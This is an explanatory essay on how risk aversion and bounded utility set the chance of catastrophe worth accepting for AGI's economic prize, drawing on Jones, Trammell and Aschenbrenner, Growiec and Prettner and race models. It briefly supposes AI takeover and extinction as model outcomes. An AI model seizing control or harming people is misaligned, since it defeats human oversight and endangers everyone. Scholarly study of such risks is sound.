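# How risk aversion and limits on the value of an AGI prize change the catastrophe risk worth taking

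## The gamble and the ideas needed to analyse it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do almost any intellectual work that people can do. AI that far surpasses people is called superintelligence. Companies and governments are competing to build both. The first to succeed may gain enormous wealth and power, and everyone else could benefit from faster growth and better medicine. But many researchers warn that people could lose control of these systems, and that humanity could possibly go extinct. Economists and philosophers have therefore begun to study AGI as a gamble and ask how large a chance of catastrophe the prize could justify.

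In its simplest form, the decision is between keeping things as they are and taking a gamble that succeeds with probability 1 − p and ends in catastrophe with probability p. In the version in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society either goes on as before or adopts an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone on adoption.

Keeping "the present" means accepting the whole future without AGI, including its ordinary growth, deaths and dangers. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) objects to the common comparison between AGI and Russian roulette. He prefers to compare it to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, and success may bring longer lives. One can doubt this analogy, since a patient consents to surgery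 only for themselves, and still agree that the comparison should include what would happen without AGI.

### Expected, concave and bounded utility

To compare a certainty with a gamble, we need a number for each outcome. A utility function assigns these numbers so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

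The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying it is a small nuisance, with a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home has a utility of 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one, for an average of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose that carrying it has a utility of 4, a dry day without it 8, and getting wet 2. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home now averages 4.4 against 4, so the walker should leave it. Judging the AGI gamble likewise requires knowing how much better success is than the present and how much worse catastrophe is, not just the order of the three.

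Extra money usually adds less utility as a person gets richer. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, first published in Latin in 1738, Bernoulli (1954) imagines a very poor man with a lottery ticket that has equal chances of paying 20,000 ducats or nothing. The average payout is 10,000 ducats, but the man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. Such utility is concave, meaning that each further unit of a good adds less than the one before, and this makes a person averse to risk in that good.

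Bernoulli proposed that the utility gained from an extra ducat is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. Suppose someone who owns 100 ducats stakes 50 of them on a fair coin toss. They will end up with either 50 or 150 ducats, an average of 100, but with logarithmic utility this prospect is worth only as much to them as having √(50 × 150) ducats, or just under 87, for certain. Taking the bet is therefore equivalent to losing about 13 ducats. For someone who starts with 200 ducats, the same bet is equivalent to losing only about six.

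Bernoulli applied the same calculation to insurance. A merchant has a cargo worth 10,000 rubles on a route where five ships in a hundred sink, and the premium is 800 rubles. The average loss is only 500 rubles, less than the premium. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy the insurance anyway if the rest of his fortune is below about 5,043 rubles, but not if it is above that.

Concave utility can still grow without limit, which matters a great deal for very large prizes. The standard illustration is the St. Petersburg game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The average payout is infinite because each possible flip adds $1 to it. A player with logarithmic utility would value the game at only $4. But if the prizes are instead $4, $16, $256, $65,536 and so on, each the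 square of the one before, the logarithm doubles at every step and that player's expected utility is infinite.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Karl Menger concluded in 1934 that the only solution to the paradox is an upper limit on utility. His claim is probably too strong, because other philosophers would rather ignore very small probabilities or amend the averaging rule. Still, his proposal, bounded utility, is the one that matters most for AGI. It means that utility never rises above a fixed ceiling, however large the prize.

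A limit on how much money can improve a life changes how a person should treat an enormous prize. Suppose someone scores destitution at 0, their present life at 90, and the best life that any amount of money could buy at 100. A bet that risks destitution can gain them at most 10 points and lose them 90, so it makes little difference whether the jackpot is a hundred million dollars or a hundred trillion.

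### The risk cutoff

The highest probability of catastrophe at which the gamble is still better than declining it is the risk cutoff. Write u0 for the utility of the present, u1 for the utility of success and uD for the utility of catastrophe. The gamble has an expected utility of (1 − p) × u1 + p × uD, and it is worth taking if this exceeds u0. Rearranging gives

p < (u1 − u0) / (u1 − uD).

The numerator is how much better success would be than the present, and the denominator is how much better the best outcome would be than the worst. For the person above, the cutoff is (100 − 90) / (100 − 0), or 10%.

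If catastrophe means death and death has a utility of zero, the formula simplifies to 1 − u0/u1, the form Jones uses. Setting death at zero is only a choice of scale, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero at different temperatures. Adding 50 to all three utilities leaves both differences in the formula unchanged, and doubling all three doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the result is the same either way.

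How far the present lies above death is not a choice of scale. A second person might put death at 0, the present at 10 and success at 20. Success would add 10 points, just as it would for someone at 90 with a ceiling of 100, but the second person's cutoff is 50% instead of 10% because they have only 10 points to lose, not 90.

Bernoulli's logarithmic curve puts the cutoff at zero. He counted a person's ability to earn as part of their wealth, so someone has zero wealth only if they starve. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and when uD is minus infinity, no chance of death is worth taking. Bernoulli accordingly thought that anyone who stakes their entire fortune is a fool, whatever they might win. Most modern work instead treats death as a separate outcome with a finite utility. This seems right, since people often accept small risks of death for better pay or a quicker journey.

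The formula also lets us calculate the cutoff that p must stay below for the gamble to be worth taking, without first agreeing on p itself. Estimates of p are judgements, and they differ widely. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a high case of 75% and a low case of 25% for development at full speed, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes 15%.

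This analysis assumes that expected utility is the right standard, which not everyone accepts. The theory predicts real choices badly in many situations, and it is also disputed as an account of how people ought to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a survey of rival theories, describes four challenges of this second kind. Two of them, unbounded value and the absence of precise probabilities, apply fairly directly to AGI.

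### A standard family of curves

To get numbers out of the cutoff one needs a particular utility function. Most of the economic work on AGI uses constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA, a family of functions over consumption c (what a person spends and uses up in a year). A single parameter, γ, sets how sharply the curve bends:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

When γ = 0, utility is a straight line, and an extra dollar is worth the same to everyone. When γ = 1, utility is Bernoulli's logarithm. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative and shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility approaches a ceiling of ū.

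Suppose someone with an income of 100 can flip a coin that will either double it or halve it. At γ = 0, the flip is worth a sure income of 125, the average of 200 and 50, so they should take it. At γ = 1, it is worth √(200 × 50) = 100, which is what they already have. At γ = 2, utility is ū − 1/c, and the average of 1/200 and 1/50 is 1/80, so the flip is worth 80 and they should refuse it. The table also gives this person's risk cutoff, with the halving of income treated as the catastrophe.

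| γ | Sure income worth as much as the coin flip | Highest acceptable chance of halving, if success doubles income | The same, if success brings unlimited income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 67% | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% | anything below 100% |
| 2 | 80 | 33% | 50% |

The last column shows the effect of the ceiling. When γ is 0 or 1, a large enough prize justifies any risk short of certainty, but when γ is 2, even unlimited income does not justify more than a 50% chance of losing half of what one has.

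When the catastrophe is death, the result also depends on ū, because ū sets how much better life is than death. If γ is above 1 and ū is zero, every level of consumption has negative utility, so death, which has utility zero, would be preferable to any life. Jones determines ū from v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of a person's own consumption. It equals u(c) / (u′(c) × c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. By American estimates, preventing the death of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth around $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is around $40,000 a year, so v(c) is about 6.

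Estimates like this one generally come from the small risks that individuals take with their own lives, and they may not carry over to a gamble with everyone's. Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, so their cutoffs would be lower.

### What turns the gamble into a race

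So far there has been one decision-maker, who can decline. Builders of AGI have rivals, and this changes what declining means.

A contest is a game in which rivals spend effort to raise their chance of winning a prize. In the simplest version, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, so a player who spends three units of effort against a rival's one has a 75% chance of winning. In Gan's model the effort is research, and a lab that reaches advanced AI sooner is more likely to win the commercial prize.

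An AGI race adds the risk of a shared catastrophe, a disaster that strikes every contestant, whoever caused it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that both lose all profits permanently if the leader pushes the technology past an unknown threshold. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out what every lab has at stake. With three identical labs, each considers only its own third of the group's loss when it decides how fast to go.

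Some invented numbers show how this can undo a person's caution. Suppose two rivals both value the present at 90, winning safely at 100, a safe win by the other side at 80, and catastrophe at 0. If only one of them races, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. If both race, they cut corners and the risk rises to 20%, with each equally likely to win. A rival who expects the other to hold back should hold back too, because racing is worth 0.85 × 100 = 85, less than the present's 90. But if the other side is going to race, holding back is worth only 0.85 × 80 = 68, while racing is worth 0.8 × (100 + 80)/2 = 72. If both race, each therefore ends up with an expected value of 72 instead of the 90 they started with. They also run a 20% risk of catastrophe, although neither would accept more than 10% if the choice were theirs alone.

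Roussel and colleagues call this situation a trust game. Fudenberg and Koh also find that when the risk of disaster is high compared with the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

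Trust would not always be enough to stop a race. If winning matters more, or catastrophe seems less bad, racing may be each side's best choice whatever the other does. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market exceeds a critical size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Three questions remain. The first is how the curvature of utility changes the risk cutoff. Jones's cutoffs fall steeply as γ rises, at least when the prize is consumption alone. The second is how curvature changes the effort that rivals put into a contest when spending more improves the odds of winning but leaves the loser poorer. The third is whose utility should go into the formula. Bernoulli's merchant should buy or refuse the same insurance depending on his fortune, and the people with a stake in AGI differ by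 far more than that. Even the cooperative outcome in Gan's model, where all the labs follow one rule, maximises only the labs' joint payoff and leaves out everyone else's gains and losses. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, concludes that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept more.

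## How the shape of utility sets the acceptable risk

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) is the most direct attempt to quantify the risk cutoff. It appeared as a working paper in 2023 and in *American Economic Review: Insights* the following year. In one of its two models, society pursues AI-driven growth a year at a time and decides when to stop; in the other, it faces a single gamble. When AI only raises consumption, the acceptable risk depends mainly on how sharply the utility function curves. Jones also considers an AI that lengthens lives, which changes the acceptable risk a great deal.

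### What a year of life is worth

To compare utility functions fairly, we need each to place the same value on the present. Jones sets ū so that each of them gives the average American the same value of a year of life, v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = 6. If utility were equal to consumption, v would be 1, and a year of life would be worth no more than the goods consumed in it. With a concave curve it is worth more, because the first units of food and shelter matter far more than the last units of anything, and someone who loses a year loses all of them. Now choose units so that the average American's consumption is 1. The slope of every CRRA curve at that point is also 1, so the utility of the present is 6 whatever γ is. This requires ū to be 5 when γ = 0, 6 when γ = 1, 7 when γ = 2 and 6.5 when γ = 3. All four curves then pass through the same point at the same slope, and they differ only in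 how fast they flatten out above it.

With γ = 2, utility can never exceed 7, and the average American's is already 6, so they are six-sevenths of the way from death to the best life that any amount of consumption could buy. With γ = 3, they are 92% of the way. Most of Jones's results for consumption follow from how little utility is left to gain.

### Buying growth one year at a time

In the year-by-year model, consumption grows at a rate g for as long as society runs the AI, and each year of running it carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times what it was, and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep things simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. T is therefore a measure of how intensively society uses AI more than a stretch of calendar time.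 A planner, meaning an imagined decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare, chooses T to maximise

e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c0 × e^(gT).

The full expression also contains the population size and the discounted number of future years. Both multiply the gain and the loss equally, so they cancel. A society of a thousand people should therefore choose the same T as one of eight billion.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which adds g × u′(c) × c to utility. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c) altogether. The planner should continue as long as

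g × u′(c) × c > δ × u(c).

Dividing both sides by δ × u′(c) × c gives v(c) < g/δ. The planner should therefore stop at the level of consumption c* where

v(c*) = g/δ.

Jones sets the growth rate with AI, g, at 10% a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and the annual risk of catastrophe, δ, at 1%, so g/δ is 10. At the start, life is worth six years' consumption (v = 6), so a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so the planner starts using it. As people get richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, and the planner stops when v reaches 10.

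The curvature of utility determines how much richer people must get before v(c) reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c must reach 4, a 55-fold rise in consumption. With γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%. With γ = 3, v(c) rises with the square of consumption, and a 27% increase is enough.

| γ | Years of AI at 10% growth | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
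|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

For comparison, American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. A planner with linear utility would never stop, because v falls towards 1 as consumption grows and each further year looks more worthwhile than the last. Expected utility keeps rising while the chance of survival falls towards zero, which is the same difficulty as in the St. Petersburg game.

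If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so planners with γ = 1, 2 or 3 all refuse to start. Because their utility curves match at the present, they all start if δ is below g/6, or about 1.7%, and γ affects only how long they continue. For the logarithmic planner, that time is extremely sensitive to δ. Raising the yearly risk from 1% to 1.5% cuts it from 40 years to fewer than seven, and cuts the total risk from 33% to under 10%. Nobody can estimate the danger of AI to within half a percentage point a year, so the one-in-three figure deserves little weight as a recommendation.

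Jones acknowledges that he made up both values of δ. His later work gives some reason to think that g/δ is lower than 10. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth depends on "weak links", the tasks that people must still do. AI would have to automate the vast majority of them before growth could accelerate much. But damage to a single link can do great harm, for example if someone uses AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. The danger could therefore arrive well before growth accelerates.

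The stopping rule also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how much risk to accept. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average, and 13 to someone who consumes twice the average. At 10% growth, the poorer person should want to start even if the yearly risk is 2%, and the richer one should refuse even at 1%. The direction seems right, but I would not apply this utility curve at much lower levels of consumption. With γ = 2 and v = 6, utility reaches zero at about $5,700 a year. This would mean that anyone who consumes less is better off dead, but a great many people live on less and plainly value their lives.

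### One gamble for one prize

The 33% in the table is the amount of risk a logarithmic planner would choose when each year of growth adds its own risk. The risk cutoff is instead the most risk that planner would accept for the whole prize. For a 55-fold rise in consumption, the cutoff is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Stating the problem this way also avoids having to guess g and δ.

Suppose success immediately multiplies everyone's consumption, failure kills everyone, and refusing leaves consumption permanently unchanged. The highest acceptable risk of failure is then 1 − 6/u(c), where c is consumption after success. If consumption rises a million-fold, u(c) is 1,000,005 with linear utility, about 19.8 with logarithmic utility, and 6.999999 with γ = 2.

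| γ | Cutoff if consumption doubles | If it rises tenfold | If it rises a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 60% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 10% | 28% | 70% |
| 2 | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% |

The acceptable risk is fairly similar across the four curves for a doubling, but very different for a million-fold rise. With γ = 2, a tenfold rise justifies a risk of 13%, and a million-fold rise adds only about one percentage point. Two people with γ = 2 can therefore accept nearly the same risk even if one expects AGI to make everyone ten times richer and the other expects a million times.

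For γ above 1, the cutoff for unlimited consumption is

1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v).

The cutoff now depends only on the curvature of utility and the present value of life, v, and not on the size of the prize. The estimate of v matters quite a lot. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts American consumption per person at $56,000 in 2023, well above the $40,000 used to get v = 6. If a year of life is still worth $250,000, v falls to about 4.5, and the cutoff at γ = 2 rises from 14% to 18%.

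The formula also shows that a ceiling on utility does not by itself make someone cautious. With γ = 1.01, the ceiling is 106 and present utility is 6, so the cutoff is 94%. The acceptable risk depends on how close people already are to the ceiling, which is more accurate than Jones's conclusion that it depends critically on whether utility is bounded.

### When the alternative also grows

A society that turns down AGI would normally still grow richer. In Jones's model of a one-time gamble, consumption without AI grows by 2% a year. With AI, it either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. The planner adds up utility over all future years, counting each year about 2% less than the one before. Half of this discount reflects ordinary deaths, and the other half reflects impatience, after an adjustment for births.

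With γ = 2, the future would be worth 6/0.02 = 300 if consumption stayed at today's level forever, and 7/0.02 = 350 if everyone were at the utility ceiling from today. Ordinary growth of 2% makes it worth 325, and growth of 10% makes it worth about 342. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/342, or 4.9%, for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%, for infinite consumption. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the cutoff for infinite consumption would be 1 − 300/350, or 14%, as in the previous table. Ordinary growth halves that cutoff because it would deliver half of the gain anyway.

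| γ | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption | The same, if consumption would otherwise never grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 94% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 14% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 8% |

When γ = 3, utility levels off so early that ordinary growth delivers two-thirds of the gain expected from AGI, and the cutoff for acceptable risk falls by two-thirds. Ordinary growth makes almost no difference when γ = 1.01, because utility is still far below its upper bound.

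Jones uses γ = 1.01 as a stand-in for logarithmic utility. With γ at 1 or below, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%, so any chance of survival would be enough to justify the risk. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics works with γ above 1. An unappealing implication is some reason to doubt a utility function, but whether γ is above 1 is an empirical question.

### Why patience lowers the cutoff

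It might seem that someone who cares more about the distant future should accept more risk for a prize that lasts forever. With γ above 1 the opposite is true. If r is the yearly discount and g0 is the growth rate without AI, Jones's cutoff for infinite consumption is

1 / (1 + (γ − 1) × v) × r / (r + (γ − 1) × g0).

The left-hand fraction is the cutoff if the present would otherwise never improve, and the right-hand fraction is the share of the gain that ordinary growth would not bring. With γ = 2 and growth of 2%, the cutoff is 7.1% at a discount rate of 2%, 4.8% at 1% and 0.7% at 0.1%. The cutoff approaches zero as the discount rate approaches zero.

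The reason is that ordinary growth also takes people almost to the ceiling, so a singularity just gets them there sooner. With γ = 2, the total benefit of getting there sooner, without any discounting, is worth about seven years of life at the ceiling. A catastrophe eliminates every year that would have followed, and the total value of those years grows without limit as the planner's discount rate approaches zero. Since the benefit stays bounded, the acceptable risk shrinks toward zero.

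This depends on both the ceiling on utility and growth without AI. If consumption would stagnate without AI, g0 is zero, the right-hand fraction equals 1, and the cutoff stays at 14% however patient the planner is. With logarithmic utility, a more patient planner accepts more risk, because the gap between fast and slow growth keeps widening. The cutoff for 10% growth is about 36% at a discount rate of 2%, 50% at 1%, and close to 80% with almost no discounting.

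### Paying to reduce the risk

So far the planner could only accept or refuse the risk, but often it is possible to pay to reduce it. The same utility curve determines how much to pay. People who gain little from extra consumption and would lose a lot by dying should give up a good deal of consumption for safety.

Jones's 2025 paper starts from the $10 million that American agencies typically use for the value of a life. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk falls within the next two decades, this comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

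To account for how well spending reduces risk, Jones models a society with γ = 2 that faces a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Even with no weight on future generations, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in a third, mostly because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

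The baseline figure of 15.8% of GDP is too high. Spending that much for ten years would cost each person about 1.6 years of consumption, or nearly $90,000. It would lower their risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model appears to compare the value of life with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten years. If all ten years are counted, the baseline assumptions justify no spending for a 1% risk, and 15.8% of GDP would be right for a risk of about 10%. For a 5% risk, which is around the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the corrected figure is about 8% of GDP. The simulations use the same equation, so their percentages are also too high for the risks they assume.

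Spending more than today can be justified without the model. According to an estimate reported in DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 *New York Times* article, the world spent a little over $100 million in 2024 on reducing existential risk from AI. At $10 million a life, about 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so an extra billion dollars would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 3.4 million. The first few billion would quite plausibly do that, even if the last part of a year's GDP would not. When Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) interviewed Jones, he declined to name an exact figure but said it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That seems right, but his claim that it should be at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, holds only if the risk is larger or the spending more effective than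 his baseline assumes.

Governments may underspend on safety even if they accept this reasoning. *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh published by the Australian Treasury, points out that a country that pays for safety bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

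### Whether richer societies buy more safety

When γ is above 1, people care less about further consumption and more about survival as they get richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this to a growing society. Better technology raises A, the most that people could consume. A planner lets them consume a fraction x of A and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky methods or paying to detect pandemics. The yearly probability of catastrophe is proportional to A^α × x^β, so it rises as technology improves and falls as people consume a smaller fraction of A. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α, so a society that kept its consumption constant and put all further gains into safety would become steadily safer.

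While people are poor, the planner gives up no consumption and the danger rises with technology. Above a certain level of wealth, the planner gives up a growing share of potential consumption. If γ is above 1, the yearly danger eventually falls fast enough for the total over all time to be finite, which gives humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is exactly 1, the danger falls too slowly and catastrophe is certain in the end. If γ is below 1, the danger never goes to zero. In an illustration with γ = 1.5 and a present danger of 0.1% a year, the danger rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%.

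Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that faster growth usually makes humanity safer, although they rely on the same curvature of utility that leads Jones's planner to turn down AGI. They disagree with Jones's assumption that a society that turns down AGI faces no risk of extinction. In the 2025 version of their paper, they object that standing still is not safe if any dangerous technology already exists, and that growth can bring protective technology and greater willingness to pay for safety sooner. Danger in the status quo raises the acceptable risk from AGI if success would reduce that danger. But their strongest results concern dangers that persist for as long as a technology exists, and they assume that all technology speeds up together. When the danger comes from developing something new, as it does in Jones's gamble, they find that the effect of speed on total risk is ambiguous.

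*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues from the same effect that if society can capture more of the wealth from AI before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous, it will behave more cautiously when the danger arrives.

If the danger is close, however, it would be a mistake to wait until people are richer to invest in safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable AI, and safety research. At full speed, the transition from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. Gan finds that when the lab takes computing power from customers for safety research, it should take a larger share at the start. Safety knowledge gained early reduces the danger throughout the transition, while knowledge gained near the end reduces little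 of it, because in this model the lab's choices stop adding to the danger once the transition is over. Gan also counts a lost unit of customer service equally at every date, so in the model the sacrifice does not become easier as AI makes people richer.

Spending early in this way reduces the services customers receive during the period by 11.5%. It also cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in Gan's high case and from 25% to 14% in the low case. Even 14% is about twice the risk that Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept in exchange for infinite consumption.

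## Whether the value of the prize really levels off

The case for caution over AGI's economic prize depends on γ being clearly above 1. If consumption would otherwise stay constant and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, unlimited consumption justifies an extinction risk of up to 14% at γ = 2, 25% at 1.5 and 45% at 1.2. At 1 or below, it justifies any risk short of certainty. Economists cannot estimate γ precisely enough to rule out any of these values, and their estimates come from choices between fairly ordinary incomes.

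### What people's choices suggest about γ

One way to estimate γ is from the highest premium people will pay for insurance. Someone with savings of 100 and a 10% chance of losing half of them faces an average loss of 5. They should pay up to 6.7 for full cover if their γ is 1, and up to 9.1 if it is 2. But people also insure against small losses. Someone with $100,000 who pays $75 to insure a $500 phone against a 10% chance of loss would need a γ of about 175. With a γ that high, they would also refuse a coin flip that could lose them $1,000, however much they could win. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so some insurance must reflect a dislike of losses that has little to do with the curvature of utility.

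Working hours are also evidence about γ. When wages rise, each hour of work buys more, but people also need the money less. If people live on their wages and their enjoyment of consumption does not depend on how much they work, the two effects cancel out at γ = 1. Above 1, people work less as wages rise, and at very high values they would take almost the whole gain as free time. In practice, people have used much of the rise in wages to consume more, so γ is unlikely to be very high.

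How much people save also suggests that γ is fairly low. In the standard model, people are content with their rate of saving when the interest rate equals their impatience plus γ times the growth of their consumption. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the interest rate would be 4% if γ is 1.5, but 11% if γ is 5. But *New Products and Long Term Welfare* points out that people buy bonds even though stocks return much more, which makes sense only if γ is very high.

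The way the value of life changes with income gives another check on whether utility has a ceiling. In Jones's framework, a year of life is worth u(c)/u′(c) in money, and a 1% rise in income raises that value by about γ + 1/v per cent. With v = 6, a 10% rise in income should raise it by 23% if γ is 2, and by 12% if γ is 1. If the value rose only in proportion to income, γ would be 0.83 and utility would have no ceiling. A modest difference in how fast the value of life rises with income is therefore enough to determine whether the ceiling exists.

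Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and prefer 1.5. They think this range comfortably covers the reasonable estimates from earlier research. A blogger, harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, also puts measured γ at around 1.5. That seems a fair best guess, but values in the lower part of the range imply no ceiling on the value of the prize.

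### From ordinary incomes to a million-fold gain

Even a precise estimate of γ at today's incomes might not hold for someone a million times richer. Suppose γ is 2 until consumption reaches ten times today's average, and 1 from then on. Researchers who studied people on ordinary incomes would conclude that γ is 2 at every level. But a million-fold gain would justify a 25% risk, rather than the 14% implied by a constant γ of 2, and larger gains would justify still more. If γ is instead 1 up to ten times today's average and 2 beyond that, a million-fold gain justifies a risk of about 36%, rather than the 70% implied by a constant γ of 1.

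The possibility of new goods is a more concrete reason to doubt the ceiling. Trammell imagines a society, the Golden Horde, whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility approaches a ceiling as people acquire more horses. But a middle-class American today seems better off than someone who has only horses, however many. The economists would therefore be wrong to treat the limit on what horses can add to a life as a limit on how good a life can be.

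In Trammell's model, people spread their spending evenly over a range of goods, and the utility from each good levels off separately, so the overall ceiling on utility is proportional to the number of goods. In Jones's calibration, a person with γ = 2 has a present utility of 6 and a ceiling of 7, and would accept a 14% risk of catastrophe in exchange for unlimited consumption. If AGI also doubled the range of goods, the ceiling would be 14 and the acceptable risk would be 57%. With ten times as many goods, the acceptable risk would be 91%.

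The model may also explain why saving and investing imply different values of γ. Suppose the interest rate exceeds people's impatience by 3 percentage points and consumption grows by 2% a year. The usual formula gives a γ of 1.5. But if the range of goods grows by 1% a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1%, and the true γ is 3. People dislike risk a lot at any given moment, but are still willing to save because there will be new things to buy.

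Some new products don't raise the ceiling. Trammell's example is a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which offers nothing that two ordinary loaves don't. Growth without AGI would also bring new goods, so only the extra goods that AGI brings count towards the prize. But some new goods, such as medicines, do things for people that no quantity of the old ones could, and it would be surprising if superintelligence invented nothing comparable.

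In the abstract of a related paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), Trammell writes that standard models exaggerate how far growth will lead people to switch from consumption to other goods, such as safety. New products therefore weaken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's prediction that richer societies will buy much more safety.

They also make it unclear what a million-fold rise in consumption would mean. Statisticians measure real growth by averaging the growth of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Trammell notes that this measure is well behaved only under narrow conditions, including that everyone has the same preferences. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* argues that the long-run link between GDP and welfare is just an observed regularity, and that it may not hold in a very different technological future.

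### A planner who accepts almost no risk

Growiec and Prettner reach a much more cautious result than Jones. They model an AI that can do all economically valuable work better than people. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year if people keep control of the important decisions. Much faster growth requires handing those decisions to AI, which either serves human interests or kills everyone at once. The first column of figures in the table gives the highest risk of extinction their planner would accept for growth of 30% a year, with a discount rate of 3%.

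| γ | Growiec and Prettner's cutoff | The same model with a year of life worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything below 100% | anything below 100% |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Most of the drop from 45% to 0.28% comes from how Growiec and Prettner value the present in their model, rather than from curvature. They set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, below which people die. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, as if people could subsist on roughly a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, people would already be at 99.5% of the highest possible utility, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, rising to about 47,000 years at γ = 2.

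The last column of the table replaces this assumption with Jones's value of life and keeps everything else the same. Risk aversion still matters a great deal, but a planner with γ = 1.5 would now accept a 16% risk. Growiec and Prettner call their results robust because they hold across many growth rates and discount rates, but their tables never vary the ratio of today's consumption to subsistence. Their conclusion that AI must be almost completely safe therefore deserves much less confidence than the finding that risk aversion lowers the acceptable risk.

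They also consider AI that is certain to cause extinction, but only later. At γ = 1.5, their planner would accept this if extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. The planner accepts certain extinction because it discounts the future at 3% a year, so a year of life two centuries from now counts for about a four-hundredth as much as a year today.

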